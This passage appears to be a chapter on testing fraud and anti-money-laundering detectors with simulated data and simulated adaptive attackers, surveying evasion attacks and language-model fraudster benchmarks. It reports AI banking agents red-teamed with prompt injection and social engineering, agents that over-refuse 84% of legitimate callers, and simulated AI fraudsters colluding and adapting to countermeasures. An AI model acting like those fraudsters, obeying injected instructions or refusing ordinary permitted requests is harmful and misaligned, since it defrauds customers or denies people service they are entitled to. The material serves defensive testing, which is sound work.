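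Earlier simulators were much simpler. Östman and colleagues trace these back to a 2012 model of mobile payments that became PaySim in 2016. PaySim bases its customers' behaviour on a real dataset but generates each account's transactions independently, so it cannot produce a mule ring. AMLSim added networks of accounts and laundering patterns, such as cycles. It covers only layering, the stage at which criminals move money around to hide its origin, and no money enters or leaves the simulation.

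Altman and colleagues, also at IBM, built AMLworld to simulate the whole money-laundering process. Its simulated criminals earn money from nine kinds of crime, including smuggling and extortion, pass it through accounts at several banks, and spend it. Some of the laundering follows the eight patterns in AMLSim, but some is a by-product of ordinary business, as when a crime boss pays his employees. This is one of the few ways a simulator can produce laundering patterns that nobody specified beforehand.

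In most simulators, people still script the crimes. In *AMLNet* (2025), for example, each artificial customer decides when and whom to pay, but a separate component selects some customers and changes their behaviour to fit a laundering pattern. Chen and colleagues object that fixed templates make detectors look more robust than they are. They instead start with examples of illicit networks and edit them by adding intermediaries, splitting or merging accounts, and shifting amounts and times. Detectors do substantially worse on the resulting data than on older datasets, which Chen and colleagues present as a sign that the data is both difficult and realistic. The data is certainly difficult, but the low scores don't show that it is realistic. Chen and colleagues chose the edits partly to reduce detection, so scores would be low whether or not real launderers behave that way.

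A simulator lets the team change one rule and rerun the simulation. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) uses AMLSim because it allows tests that remove a laundering pattern or weaken a clue. Campo and Antonio (2024), in *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data*, offer similar controls for false insurance claims. The user sets how rare fraud is, how strongly each feature predicts it and how investigators choose which claims to examine. In one of their two demonstrations, a claim is more likely to be fraudulent if it is linked to other fraudulent claims, and in the other such links make no difference. An insurer could use both to check whether a detector that relies on these links still works when fraudsters act alone.

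Östman and colleagues simulated money launderers who used three patterns in the first half of the simulation and new ones in the second. Detectors trained on the first half got worse as the test period moved into the second, improved for a while, and then got worse again. The new patterns began with many accounts paying into one, or one paying many, which the detectors had already learned to recognise. An attack can therefore be new overall but start with familiar steps. A team should check which parts of a simulated attack the detector catches before concluding that it can handle new ones.

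Simulators are also sensitive to their settings. Altman and colleagues warn that small changes can greatly alter overall results, such as the share of payments that are laundering. If a detector's recall changes a lot when somebody adjusts how often simulated people buy groceries, that recall reflects the simulator's settings as much as the detector's ability.

### Data for a fraud in which the victim pays

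The FCA expert group's report describes a case where simulation was the only practical choice. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks a customer into sending money herself, for example by posing as her son in a text message. The FCA and Britain's Payment Systems Regulator wanted data on such scams for an event in September 2022 where teams would build ways to prevent them. The regulators had real banking data with the names disguised, but no labelled frauds, no way to follow money between banks and no phone records.

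The regulators and an outside firm simulated two years in the lives of artificial consumers, who earned wages, paid bills and sent messages to people they knew. They had ruled out a learned generator because it would have needed complete, labelled records from several banks and phone companies, which nobody could have assembled in the three months left. They then added fraudsters to the simulation. Each consumer had a vulnerability setting that affected whether a scam would succeed, and a successful scam led to payments that matched its type. Because the simulation recorded everything, a team could compare a victim's text messages with her payments, which no bank can normally do.

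The designers checked the scams with experts and against industry figures on their frequency and size, but made them more common than in real life so that participants had enough to work with. They also gave shops and employers unlimited stock and cash. These shortcuts are reasonable for an event about new ideas, but in a test of a deployed detector, the extra scams would inflate precision and the simplified businesses would leave out much of the innocent activity that causes false alarms. The expert group warns that models built on the data need careful testing before anyone relies on them.

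### Why learned generators repeat the past

A generator learned from data needs no rules about how people behave. It works out the patterns in real records and produces new records with the same patterns. The FCA expert group gives a simple procedure for making artificial card fraud from past cases:

1. Choose a field at random, such as the amount, and draw a value according to how often it occurs in past fraud. Suppose this gives £2,000.
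2. Choose another field, such as the type of shop, and draw a value according to how often it occurs in past frauds of about £2,000. This might give an electronics shop.
3. Continue in the same way for the remaining fields, such as whether the purchase was online or in a shop.
4. Discard the record if it is too close to a real one, and start again.

If each draw takes account of all the earlier ones, the chance of getting a particular record is

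P(amount) × P(shop | amount) × P(channel | amount, shop) = P(amount, shop, channel).

The right-hand side is how often that combination occurs in past fraud. If 30% of past frauds were online purchases of electronics, about 30% of the artificial ones will be too. If no past fraud involved an AI shopping agent, the chance of drawing one is zero, however many records are generated. The procedure also generates each payment separately, so it would never produce the mule ring's 168 connected payments.

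The expert group judges the output partly by its statistical similarity to the original frauds. That standard is right for giving a detector more training examples, but not for simulating a novel threat, because a really new attack would be too unlike the original frauds to meet it.

More sophisticated generators have the same limitation, for slightly different reasons:

- SMOTE, an older method, creates records in between existing ones. From frauds of £100 and £300 it might make one of £200.
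- A generative adversarial network trains two models against each other. One produces records and the other tries to tell them from real ones, so the first learns to avoid anything that past fraud does not contain.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from real records, then starts from pure noise and cleans it up until it resembles them.
- A language model trained on transactions predicts each piece of a record from the pieces before it, much as the field-by-field procedure does.

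These models make records that nobody has seen before, and some are useful variants. They also make mistakes, which can look like novelty. In *Synthetic Data Applications in Finance*, a survey from J.P. Morgan, Potluru, Borrajo and colleagues (2024) trained several generators on card data in which a third of the records were fraudulent. In the output of two of the adversarial networks, about three quarters were fraudulent. A generator can get the proportions this wrong without producing any new type of fraud.

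A general-purpose language model is a partial exception, because its training text describes frauds that the bank has never suffered. It can write scenarios based on them, but someone still has to check the amounts and timing. The FCA group remarks, in a discussion of credit scoring, that "one cannot create information from nothing". For a new attack, the missing information has to come from a rule, a deliberate change to the generator or someone with relevant knowledge.

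A deliberate change can be small. For example, the team could set the channel to "AI shopping agent" and let the generator fill in the amount and type of shop from ordinary online fraud. The resulting event is new, but the team chose only the channel. The other details depend on the assumption that criminals would use shopping agents to buy the same things as before, which the team should question.

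Learned generators are better suited to the background activity, because banks have millions of examples of ordinary customers and the background should resemble them. SynthAML, a public dataset that Östman and colleagues describe, contains 16 million transactions generated by a statistical model fitted to the records of the Danish bank Spar Nord. A team without access to real payments could place a scripted attack in such data, but it would have to check that the accounts have the histories and connections the attack requires.

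### Six levels of distance from real data

Potluru and colleagues sort artificial data into six levels by how well the data protect customers' privacy. The levels are also a useful guide to where an unseen attack could come from.

| Level | How the data arise | Use in testing for a novel threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real records with identifying details hidden | Background |
| 2 | The same, with added noise or swapped values | Background, if the noise leaves account histories intact |
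| 3 | A generator learned from real records | Background and close variants of known attacks |
| 4 | The same, after tests that try to extract private information | As for level 3 |
| 5 | Simulation by rules, adjusted to match real statistics | Background and new attacks |
| 6 | Simulation by rules, with no such adjustment | New attacks, and checks that the software can process them |

Potluru and colleagues recommend levels 3 and 4 for improving and testing AI models, and levels 5 and 6 mainly for testing software. That makes sense when the model will face events like those it has already seen. For a new threat, the attack itself has to come from level 5 or 6, because the first four levels start from records that do not contain it. Elsewhere in the survey, they note that simulators can produce rare or extreme scenarios missing from the data.

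A single test can mix levels. The mule ring combines a level 1 background with a level 6 attack, and the team could raise the attack to level 5 by taking the victims' payment sizes from published scam statistics. The team should record these choices as it makes them. The FCA group recommends a "data card", a short document that describes how the data were made and where they are weak. For the mule ring, the card would list the twelve accounts, the source of every amount and delay, and the features the team recomputed. Someone who doubts the result can then change one of these and run the test again.

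## Simulating an attacker who adapts to the detector

The mule ring in the previous section follows a script. If the bank freezes the first student's account, the script still sends money through the other nine in the same way. A real gang would notice the freeze and change its approach. A scripted test therefore measures how well the detector handles the gang's first approach, but the gang will probably end up using the best approach it can find.

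Suppose a gang could carry out a fraud in eight ways, and the detector flags 95% of the payments made in each of seven ways but only 10% of those made in the eighth. Recall is 84% in a test that gives all eight ways equal weight, but it will soon fall to 10% if the gang tries them all and sticks with whatever works.

Harder scripts don't solve this. Abolfadl gave each of his five typologies an "evasive" variant, but he also fixed the evasions in advance. A more direct comparison comes from network security, where *The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes tests of automated defenders against several simulated attackers. The defenders completely blocked an attacker that followed a fixed search rule. An attacker that had learned by trial and error reached more of its goals than any other, and every defender scored significantly worse against it. This may be because it preferred a route with fewer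 steps that the defenders could observe.

### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

To build an attacker that adapts, the team replaces the script with a goal and some limits. Software then searches for the plan that maximises the attacker's expected profit over *T* attempts:

E[ Σ (*aₜgₜ* − *cₜ*) ], summed from *t* = 1 to *T*.

Here *gₜ* is what payment *t* would bring in, *aₜ* is 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if it doesn't, and *cₜ* is the cost of the attempt. The chance of success changes as the attacker learns, whereas the earlier formula for a criminal's profit used a single chance.

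*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) compares two goals for a simulated attacker. In the first, the attacker has a fixed sum to spend on disguising each payment. In the second, it goes ahead only if the gain exceeds the cost by a chosen margin, so it will spend more to disguise a €2,000 payment than a €200 one. The second seems closer to how a gang would think.

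The team also has to decide what the attacker can alter. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen et al., 2025) sorts the features of a card payment into those the attacker controls, such as the amount, those it knows but can't change, such as the type of card it has stolen, and those it doesn't know, such as what the card's owner usually buys. A team should sort each of its own detector's features this way, because moving a few between groups can greatly change the result.

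An attacker's knowledge also includes what they learn from each attempt. Lunghi and colleagues (2023) point out that investigators may block a card after a payment has gone through, so an accepted payment is an unreliable sign of success. A simulator that immediately tells the attacker the final outcome makes the attack easier than it would be in practice.

The last limit is the number of attempts. Stolen cards cost money, and each declined payment may use one up. The 2023 paper leaves open how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat. A team that sets the limit too low will miss real weaknesses, but if it sets the limit too high, the bank may give up accuracy on everyday fraud to defend against an attacker with more cards than any real gang has.

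### How much access to assume

An attacker with a full copy of the detector can test every payment in private before sending it. An attacker who sees only scores must send payments to learn anything, but can tell whether a change helped even if the detector still flags the payment. An attacker who sees only "accepted" or "declined" gets the same answer for a payment just above the threshold as for one far above it. Outside criminals usually see only these decisions, while a dishonest employee might have the full model.

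In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues varied the attacker's knowledge and kept the detectors fixed. They used about a million real transfers from a banking group to test six detectors, including one in use at a bank. They assumed that staff could review the riskiest 1% of payments. The simulated attacker could see a month of each victim's payments and controlled only the amount and timing of its own fraudulent payments. It also built a stand-in for the bank's detector and sent only the payments that the stand-in accepted.

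One of the six detectors was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. When the attacker planned ten payments of €10,000 per victim and had trained its stand-in for the detector on old data, 60% of the payments it sent escaped detection. When the attacker also knew how the bank computed its features, 52% escaped. When it had an exact copy of the detector, all of them escaped. Partial knowledge did not help the attacker here, and the results were much the same for most of the other detectors.

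The 100% figure is nearly true by definition, since an attacker with an exact copy of the detector never sends a payment that it would flag. The amount stolen is more informative. Against the weakest detector, the fully informed attacker took about €23 million of a possible €24 million.

With a plan of 20 smaller payments per victim, the random forest missed 63% of the payments but still detected 93% of the attacks, because one flagged payment is enough to expose the whole series. A detector that combined several methods caught every attack under one payment plan but only 36% under another, so a test that used only the first plan would have made the detector look excellent.

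Kireev and colleagues let their simulated attacker see the models' scores. Using about 600,000 card transactions, they allowed it to change the card type, email domain and device type, each at a set price. Averaged over three kinds of model, 45% of the frauds that the models had originally caught evaded detection when the attacker could spend up to $10 on each, 57% at $30, and 68% with no limit. The prices are the researchers' own estimates, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

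### Why image attacks do not carry over

Most research on fooling machine-learning models concerns images. The typical attack changes many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, until the model mistakes one object for another. If a team ran this kind of attack software on payment data, the results would mean very little.

"Too small to notice" has no clear meaning for a payment. Kireev and colleagues ask, for example, whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone counts as a small change. The answer hardly matters, because a fraudster does not need to fool an investigator who will never see the payment.

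A worse problem is that many payment features summarise the same past events, so an attack can't set them separately like the pixels in an image. Software that adjusts them one at a time could produce an account with five payments this week, an average of €50 and a total of €400, which no set of payments could have. Carminati and colleagues therefore had their attacker choose the payments themselves and recomputed the features from those, as a team should do with injected events.

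Image attacks also need many tries. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) measured several attacks that use only the model's decisions. One well-known method typically took 1,752 tries to alter a single image, and the classifier flagged 953 of them. A fraudster who lost a card on every flagged try would lose 953 cards to make one payment.

### A fraudster that learns from declined payments

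FRAUD-RLA is an attack designed around these difficulties. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn a reward. In each round, the software receives a stolen card, looks at the features it knows, and draws values for the ones it controls from a probability distribution. The reward is 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if not. The software then adjusts the distribution. There is no practice phase, so it has to balance trying new values against repeating ones that already work.

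Lunghi and colleagues compared FRAUD-RLA with an attack called Mimicry, which imitates a sample of at least 1,000 past payments but doesn't learn from declines. FRAUD-RLA starts without such data. The researchers tested both attacks against a random forest and a neural network, each paired with a rule that rejects extreme values. The data came from a card-payment simulator, about 250,000 real European card payments from 2013, and a generator of abstract classification problems.

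The table gives the share of fraudulent payments accepted, counted from the first attempt. In the real data, a mathematical transformation hides what each feature means, so the researchers chose at random which features the attacker could control.

| Data and attacker's position | Detector | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cards, controls every feature | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
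| | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated cards, history unknown | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Real cards, 25% of features fixed and 50% unknown | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

The two detectors had almost identical recall on held-out simulated fraud, 82% for the random forest and 81% for the neural network. A bank that ran only this test would have had no reason to prefer either. But against an attacker that didn't know the cards' history, the random forest stopped 72% of 4,000 attempts and the neural network stopped 3%.

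Because the percentages are running averages, they understate how good the attacker became. In the first row, the attacker had succeeded 370 times after 1,000 attempts (37%) and 3,000 times after 4,000 attempts (75%), so it succeeded in 2,630 of its last 3,000 attempts, or 88%. A team should report the recent rate as well as the average.

The attacker that learns, FRAUD-RLA, did not always do best. On one of the abstract problems, Mimicry got every payment past the random forest when it controlled all the features, while FRAUD-RLA got 53% past. It therefore makes sense to run a few simple attackers alongside the learning one and report whichever did the most damage.

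I wouldn't apply these percentages to a real bank. The researchers balanced the data between fraud and genuine payments, so the detectors did not have to work within a realistic alert budget. The detectors also never changed during the 4,000 frauds, and the attacker got feedback immediately. The attacker's reward did not depend on the amount, so it could have scored well with payments too small to be worth making. The researchers say that the attack is not ready for use against a real system and that it leaves out, among other things, delayed feedback and limits on payment frequency.

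### Fraudsters played by language models

When a bank's defence includes a conversation, a language model can play the fraudster. FraudBench, by Pai and Xian, does this with GPT-5.4 Nano as the caller. The bank's AI agent has 17 tools, including one for moving money, and 698 internal policy documents.

The ten mechanisms are scams in which the victim makes the payment, account takeover, card fraud, data theft, false claims by customers, prompt injection, money mules, misuse of stolen personal details, social engineering and invented identities. Gemini 3.6 Flash withstood 64.5% of the 107 attacks, Nemotron-3 Ultra 57.9%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 53.3% and gpt-oss-120b 49.5%. Together, the four agents withstood 30 of 36 card-fraud attacks, 25 of 68 chained attacks and only 5 of 36 money-mule attacks.

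These figures came from runs where the agent already had the relevant policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the documents itself, its score fell to 51.0%. Each agent faced each attack only once, and the only judge was another copy of GPT-5.4 Nano, which may have marked some unsafe conversations as safe. The runs included no honest callers, so an agent that treated every caller as a criminal could have scored well.

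The "adaptive fraud" in the paper's title is only partly adaptive. The caller chooses its words in response to the agent during a conversation and can switch to another request when one fails. But the researchers wrote its goal, knowledge and pressure tactics beforehand, including the main changes of course in the chained attacks. Nothing it learns in one call carries over to the next. Pai and Xian call the suite fixed and leave attacks that a model generates and improves to future work.

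Making the attacker adaptive can also change a test's results very little. In *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same frauds as a fixed series of messages and with an attacker that rewrote each message after seeing the agent's last action. They scored agents by averaging, over four rounds, the share of frauds refused so far. Agents that saw only the text scored 0.847 against the fixed series and 0.838 against the adaptive attacker, a negligible difference. The agents had refused 78% of the frauds at the first message, which was the same in both versions, so most conversations ended before the attacker could adapt. In the rest, the attacker's only information was whether the agent had refused, asked a question or complied.

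The same experiment shows why such a test should include honest callers. When Jiang and colleagues gave the agents a running summary of the connections and risk in each case, the score against the fixed series rose to 0.978, but the agents also refused 84% of legitimate conversations, up from 36%.

Other work comes closer to simulating an attacker that learns. Across 300 simulated dialogues in *Game of Phones* (2026), a language model playing a phone scammer chooses its strategy after seeing the results of the current conversation and the previous 20. For testing a payment detector, remembering earlier attempts matters more than replying quickly, because a gang learns mainly from one payment to the next. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated groups of AI fraudsters in 28 online scenarios and observed that they could adapt to countermeasures.

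Pai and Xian avoided heavily safety-trained models such as Claude Fable 5 for the caller because these often refuse to play a criminal, and refusals would have made the bank's agents look safer than they were. They also checked by hand that the caller delivered each attack. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) limits the effect of any one model's refusals by using eight models as both attackers and defenders in 18,648 dialogues.

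### Putting a price on evasion

Some people will probably object that the bank learns nothing from such a test, because a simulated attacker with enough knowledge and enough attempts will beat any detector. The banking experiment seems to support this objection, since the fully informed attacker evaded all six detectors.

The objection is right about tests that report only whether the attacker won, because a bank also needs to know how much the attack cost the attacker. In fraud detection, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) already measured the cost and effort of disguising frauds in *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, using data from one of Italy's largest banks. Debenedetti and colleagues calculate the attacker's cost as the total number of attempts times a small base cost, plus the number of flagged attempts times a much larger one.

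Suppose a team runs a simulated attacker against a copy of its detector for 1,000 attempts, at three alert budgets. Each attempt costs the attacker €1, each flagged attempt also costs it a €30 card, and each success brings in €50.

| Alerts reviewed per day | Attempts flagged | Gang's cost | Gang's income | Gang's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | €13,000 | €30,000 | €17,000 |
| 1,000 | 600 | €19,000 | €20,000 | €1,000 |
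| 2,000 | 750 | €23,500 | €12,500 | −€11,000 |

The gang breaks even when the detector flags about 61% of its attempts, and loses money above that rate. The bank can therefore compare the cost of 1,000 extra reviews a day with the benefit of making this fraud unprofitable. A pass-or-fail test would record only three failures, because the gang gets hundreds of payments through in every row.

Totals don't show how profit changes as the attacker learns, though. In the middle row, suppose the detector flags 350 of the first 400 attempts, while the attacker is still learning, and 250 of the remaining 600. The gang has lost €8,400 after 400 attempts, and a small gang might give up there. A gang with enough cards to continue at the later rate would have made about €142,000 after 10,000 attempts. The team should therefore report profit at several points in the run. It should also retrain the detector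 during long runs, as the bank would.

Because the prices are guesses, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend publishing both the total and flagged counts so that others can substitute their own prices. At €10 a card, the gang would make money in all three rows. Kireev and colleagues note that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because fraud that loses money at the lowest plausible prices will also lose money at higher ones.

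The example's prices can also be used to estimate what the gang would gain or lose in the FRAUD-RLA tests. In 4,000 attempts made without knowledge of the cards' history, the random forest flagged about 2,880 payments and accepted 1,120, so the gang would lose about €34,000. The neural network flagged about 120 and accepted 3,880, so the gang would make a profit of about €186,000.

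## Simulating changes in ordinary customers and conditions

A detector can also get worse even when criminals don't change their methods. Honest customers spend differently at Christmas, and a new student account can bring in thousands of people whose habits were rare in the detector's training data. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) lists seasons, unexpected events such as Covid-19 and changes to the shopping site among the causes. It also describes how improving the model that screens logins changes the mix of fraudsters who get as far as paying. The model that screens payments is then used on a different population from the one it was trained on.

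These changes are easier to simulate than an attack, because honest customers aren't trying to get past the detector. The team can usually start from real data and alter only what the scenario changes.

### Reweighting the records a bank already has

The simplest method is to give some existing records more weight than others. For example, a bank might have a larger alert budget than the one in the earlier examples. Established accounts make 90% of its legitimate payments, and 0.4% of those set off a false alert. New accounts make the other 10%, with a false-alert rate of 3%. The bank is about to launch a student account that would raise new accounts' share of legitimate payments to 30%.

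| Per million legitimate payments | False alerts, established accounts | False alerts, new accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, 10% new | 900,000 × 0.4% = 3,600 | 100,000 × 3% = 3,000 | 6,600 |
| After the launch, 30% new | 700,000 × 0.4% = 2,800 | 300,000 × 3% = 9,000 | 11,800 |

False alerts rise by 79% even though the detector hasn't changed. If the staff can't review that many, the bank will have to raise the threshold and catch less fraud. The team should therefore reweight its labelled frauds too, and recompute recall at the higher threshold.

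With more features, each record gets the weight *w*(*x*) = P_new(*x*) / P_old(*x*), the factor by which the share of such records will change. In this example, the weights are 0.30/0.10 = 3 for new accounts and 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78 for established ones.

Uneven weights make an estimate less reliable, because a few records decide more of the result. The effective sample size measures the loss:

*n*_eff = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

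For 10,000 records, Σ*w* is 10,000 and Σ*w*² is about 14,444, so *n*_eff is about 6,923, or 69% of the original.

Even that is a bit optimistic, because the formula uses only the weights. The 10,000 records contain 66 false alerts, 30 of them from new accounts. Those 30 count three times each and supply 90 of the weighted total of 118. The standard error of the estimate roughly doubles, from about 800 to about 1,700 false alerts per million. The bank can be fairly confident of a large increase, but not of the figure of 11,800 per million.

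Reweighting fails for a group with no records. If 5% of future customers will let software agents shop for them and no present customer does, the weight is 0.05/0, which is undefined. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) point out in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that data from an emergency department cannot show how a model will do in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never occur in the emergency department.

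Reweighting also misses changes within a group. The 3% rate comes from the people who open accounts today. If students set off false alerts at a 5% rate instead, the true total will be 2,800 + 15,000 = 17,800, but reweighting will still give 11,800.

A team can find out how much such failures matter by causing them on purpose. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) does this with artificial data, where the right answer is known. Its tests move part of the new population far from the old one, change outcomes only in the new population, or remove all labels from one extreme of the old data.

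### When a data fault looks like new customers

A bank's monitoring might show a sudden rise in new accounts. Newly arrived students may be opening them, or a system may have lost the opening dates of some old accounts and filled in today's date. The detector receives the same features in both cases, although in the second the accounts belong to existing customers.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. In one simulation, users actually became less active. In another, the step that matches records from two tables (a join) failed and set the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero, although their behaviour had not changed.

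They then estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, using reweighting and optimal transport. Optimal transport pairs each current record with an older labelled one and uses the older record's label, which makes sense only if the customers themselves haven't changed. The table gives the average error over 30 runs.

| What changed | Assume no effect | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
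|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method helped with one cause and did harm with the other. When both causes were present, assuming no effect was more accurate than using either method.

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing each change separately on labelled data and then combining them. To simulate the lost opening dates, a bank would overwrite that field in a copy of its established customers' records, keep the labels unchanged and score the records again. It could then reweight the results to reflect the arrival of students. This works only if the bank monitors its data pipeline, because it needs to know which fields have gone wrong.

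### Describing a shift with a few parameters

Changing one share by hand is easy, but if customers start paying more people they have never paid before, the change affects every group by a different amount. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) introduced a way to describe such a change with a few numbers.

The team picks a variable *W* that will change, here whether a payment goes to a new payee, and the variables *Z* that it depends on, such as the customer's age. It models the present probability as P(*W* = 1 | *Z*) = σ(η(*Z*)), where η is the log-odds and σ(*a*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*)) turns log-odds back into a probability. Then it adds a shift δ:

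P_δ(*W* = 1 | *Z*) = σ(η(*Z*) + δ).

If older customers send 5% of their payments to new payees and younger ones send 20%, setting δ to 0.5 raises these shares to 8% and 29%. No share can pass 100%, however large δ is. The team can also give each group its own δ. In the student-account example, the rise from 10% to 30% corresponds to a δ of 1.35.

Reweighting can estimate the effect of any such shift, but the estimates get noisy as the shift grows. Thams and colleagues therefore also derived an approximation that needs no weights. For one parameter it is

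E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δ*g* + ½δ²*h*.

Here ℓ is the loss, such as 1 for a false alert and 0 otherwise. The slope *g* is the average covariance between ℓ and *W* among records with the same *Z*, and *h* is the same for ℓ and the squared deviation of *W* from its expected value. In the student example, *g* is 0.00234 and *h* is 0.00187. The approximation gives about 11,500 false alerts per million, close to the exact 11,800. It is suited only to small shifts, because at δ = 4 it gives 30,900, which is impossible when there would be only 30,000 even if every account were new.

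### Searching for the worst shift

So far the team has chosen the shift, but it can also have software search for the most damaging shift within a limit, such as among all parameter vectors δ of length at most λ.

Thams and colleagues tested this kind of search on a classifier that predicts gender from artificial photographs of faces. Their 31 parameters controlled how traits such as baldness depend on age and gender. With the size of the shift limited to λ = 2, the search found a shift that lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In one typical run, the shift it found lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

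A search that used reweighting did worse. It found shifts that seemed to lower accuracy to 82.1%, but when the researchers generated data from those shifts, accuracy was 88.9%. The search had probably picked shifts where the estimate was noisy instead of shifts where the classifier was weak. A bank can guard against this by searching for shifts on one half of its data and measuring the drop in accuracy on the other.

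Subbaswamy and colleagues had earlier taken a different route that needs no formula for the shift. The team lists the variables that may change, *W*, and those whose mix must stay the same, *Z*. It also chooses a fraction 1 − α of the data to keep. The method then finds the part of that size on which the model does worst:

R = max over *h* of E[*h*(*W*, *Z*) μ(*W*, *Z*)] / (1 − α), subject to E[*h*(*W*, *Z*) | *Z*] = 1 − α.

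Here *h* is the chance of keeping a record, and μ is the expected loss for records of that kind. The condition makes the search keep the same fraction of every group in *Z*, so it can't get a bad result just by discarding, say, all the older customers.

In the student example, the bank can likewise let account age change, hold nothing fixed and keep a third of the payments. The worst third contains all the payments from new accounts, which are 10% of the original total, and enough from established accounts to equal another 23.3%. New accounts then make up 30% of the payments kept, and the false-alert rate is 11,800 per million. The launch is therefore the worst change in the mix of account ages that the bank can produce without counting any record more than three times.

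Subbaswamy and colleagues checked their method against a real change. They tested a model that diagnoses sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on data from 10,000 patients at a hospital that ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients. A second hospital in the same network, with similar patients, ordered it for 23%. In the first hospital's data, the worst 39% of patients for the model also had an ordering rate of 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy on them was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose 39% because they knew the second hospital's ordering rate, whereas a bank preparing for a future shift has to guess its size.

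### How large a shift to allow

Without a sensible limit, the worst case is usually absurd. In the simulated diagnosis problem that Thams and colleagues used, the worst case had doctors testing every healthy patient and no sick ones. Keeping a fixed fraction of the data did not prevent this for any fraction below 27%. A bank's search could similarly produce a simulation in which pensioners make all their payments at 3 a.m.

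A bank's own history is the best guide to how large the simulated changes should be. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, trained classifiers to tell one day's in-shop card payments from another's. The more easily a classifier could do this, the more the two days differed. The differences followed the calendar, and weekends and holidays stood out. A bank could use this method to measure the largest change it has seen, perhaps in Christmas week, then simulate changes up to that size and afterwards up to twice that size.

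Past data is little help in predicting a change that has no precedent, so testers have to rely on expert judgement. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) limits how far each feature can shift, using either past data or experts' estimates. This suits a bank well because a product manager may have a good idea whether the share of payments to new payees could double, but is unlikely to have an intuition about the distance between two probability distributions.

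*Welfare at Risk* (2025), which concerns the effects of policies on changed populations, recommends a limit about as large as the expected shift, plus a margin for sampling error. It measures shifts by chi-square divergence, the average squared weight minus 1. In its example, a shift of only 0.080 put the true value, −0.206, below the supposedly guaranteed minimum of −0.091, which was calculated without accounting for the shift. The student launch is a shift of 0.44 on the same scale.

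Setting the limit too high when training a model to withstand shifts reduces its performance, a trade-off that *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) analyses. In a test, a limit that is too high only uses some computing time and produces an alarming number, so the team can try several limits. The team can also run a reverse stress test to find how large a shift the bank could handle. If staff can review 10,000 false alerts per million payments, they run out of time when new accounts reach 23%. The bank's managers can then discuss whether that is likely.

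A method that moves records instead of reweighting them can reach values the bank has never seen. Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, change a feature's average while moving the data as little as possible. They set the new average at

*t* = *m* + τ(*q* − *m*),

where *m* is the present average, *q* is the 95th percentile and τ runs from 0 to 1. (A matching formula covers decreases.) This keeps the average within the range of existing values and makes features with different units comparable.

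The individual records, however, can be unrealistic. If the average payment is €120 and the 95th percentile is €500, τ = 0.5 gives a new average of €310. The smallest total movement that reaches this average adds €190 to every payment, so a €4 coffee costs €194. Monteiro and Loubes also point out that the moved records have no true labels, so a team can count how many the detector flags but not how many of those flags are right.

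A large shift in the data does not necessarily do much harm. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) examined fraud data with 376 features, 54% to 70% of which had changed significantly in each later period. The detector's performance did not drop significantly in any of those periods. A team should therefore choose scenarios by how much they harm the detector, and use the size of the shift only to rule out implausible ones.

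### Generating the shifted population

A bank with few new accounts may want more records of them than it has. van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, introduced a method, 3S, that generates a whole test set for the changed population:

1. Train a generator on real test data so that, given some features of a record, it can fill in the rest, including the label.
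2. Choose a new distribution for the features that will change, such as account age.
3. Draw values from it and let the generator complete each record.
4. Score the records with the model, then repeat for other shifts.

The artificial population follows the distribution P(other features | chosen features) × P_new(chosen features). The generator supplies the first factor, and the scenario supplies the second.

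Simulated data could work better than the real records, even though the generator learns from the same data, because the generator can learn patterns from all customers and apply them to a small group. Reweighting relies on the few records in that group.

Van Breugel and colleagues tested this by training seven kinds of model on American cancer patients and predicting their accuracy on British ones. The average error was 0.023 with 3S and 0.258 when they ignored the difference between the countries. Rejection sampling, which discards American records until the rest match the British mix, had an average error of 0.180. Using 3S required knowing how some features were distributed among the British patients. A bank would have to assume those distributions for a future population.

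The method also assumes that the first factor stays the same, so it shares reweighting's blindness to changes within a group.

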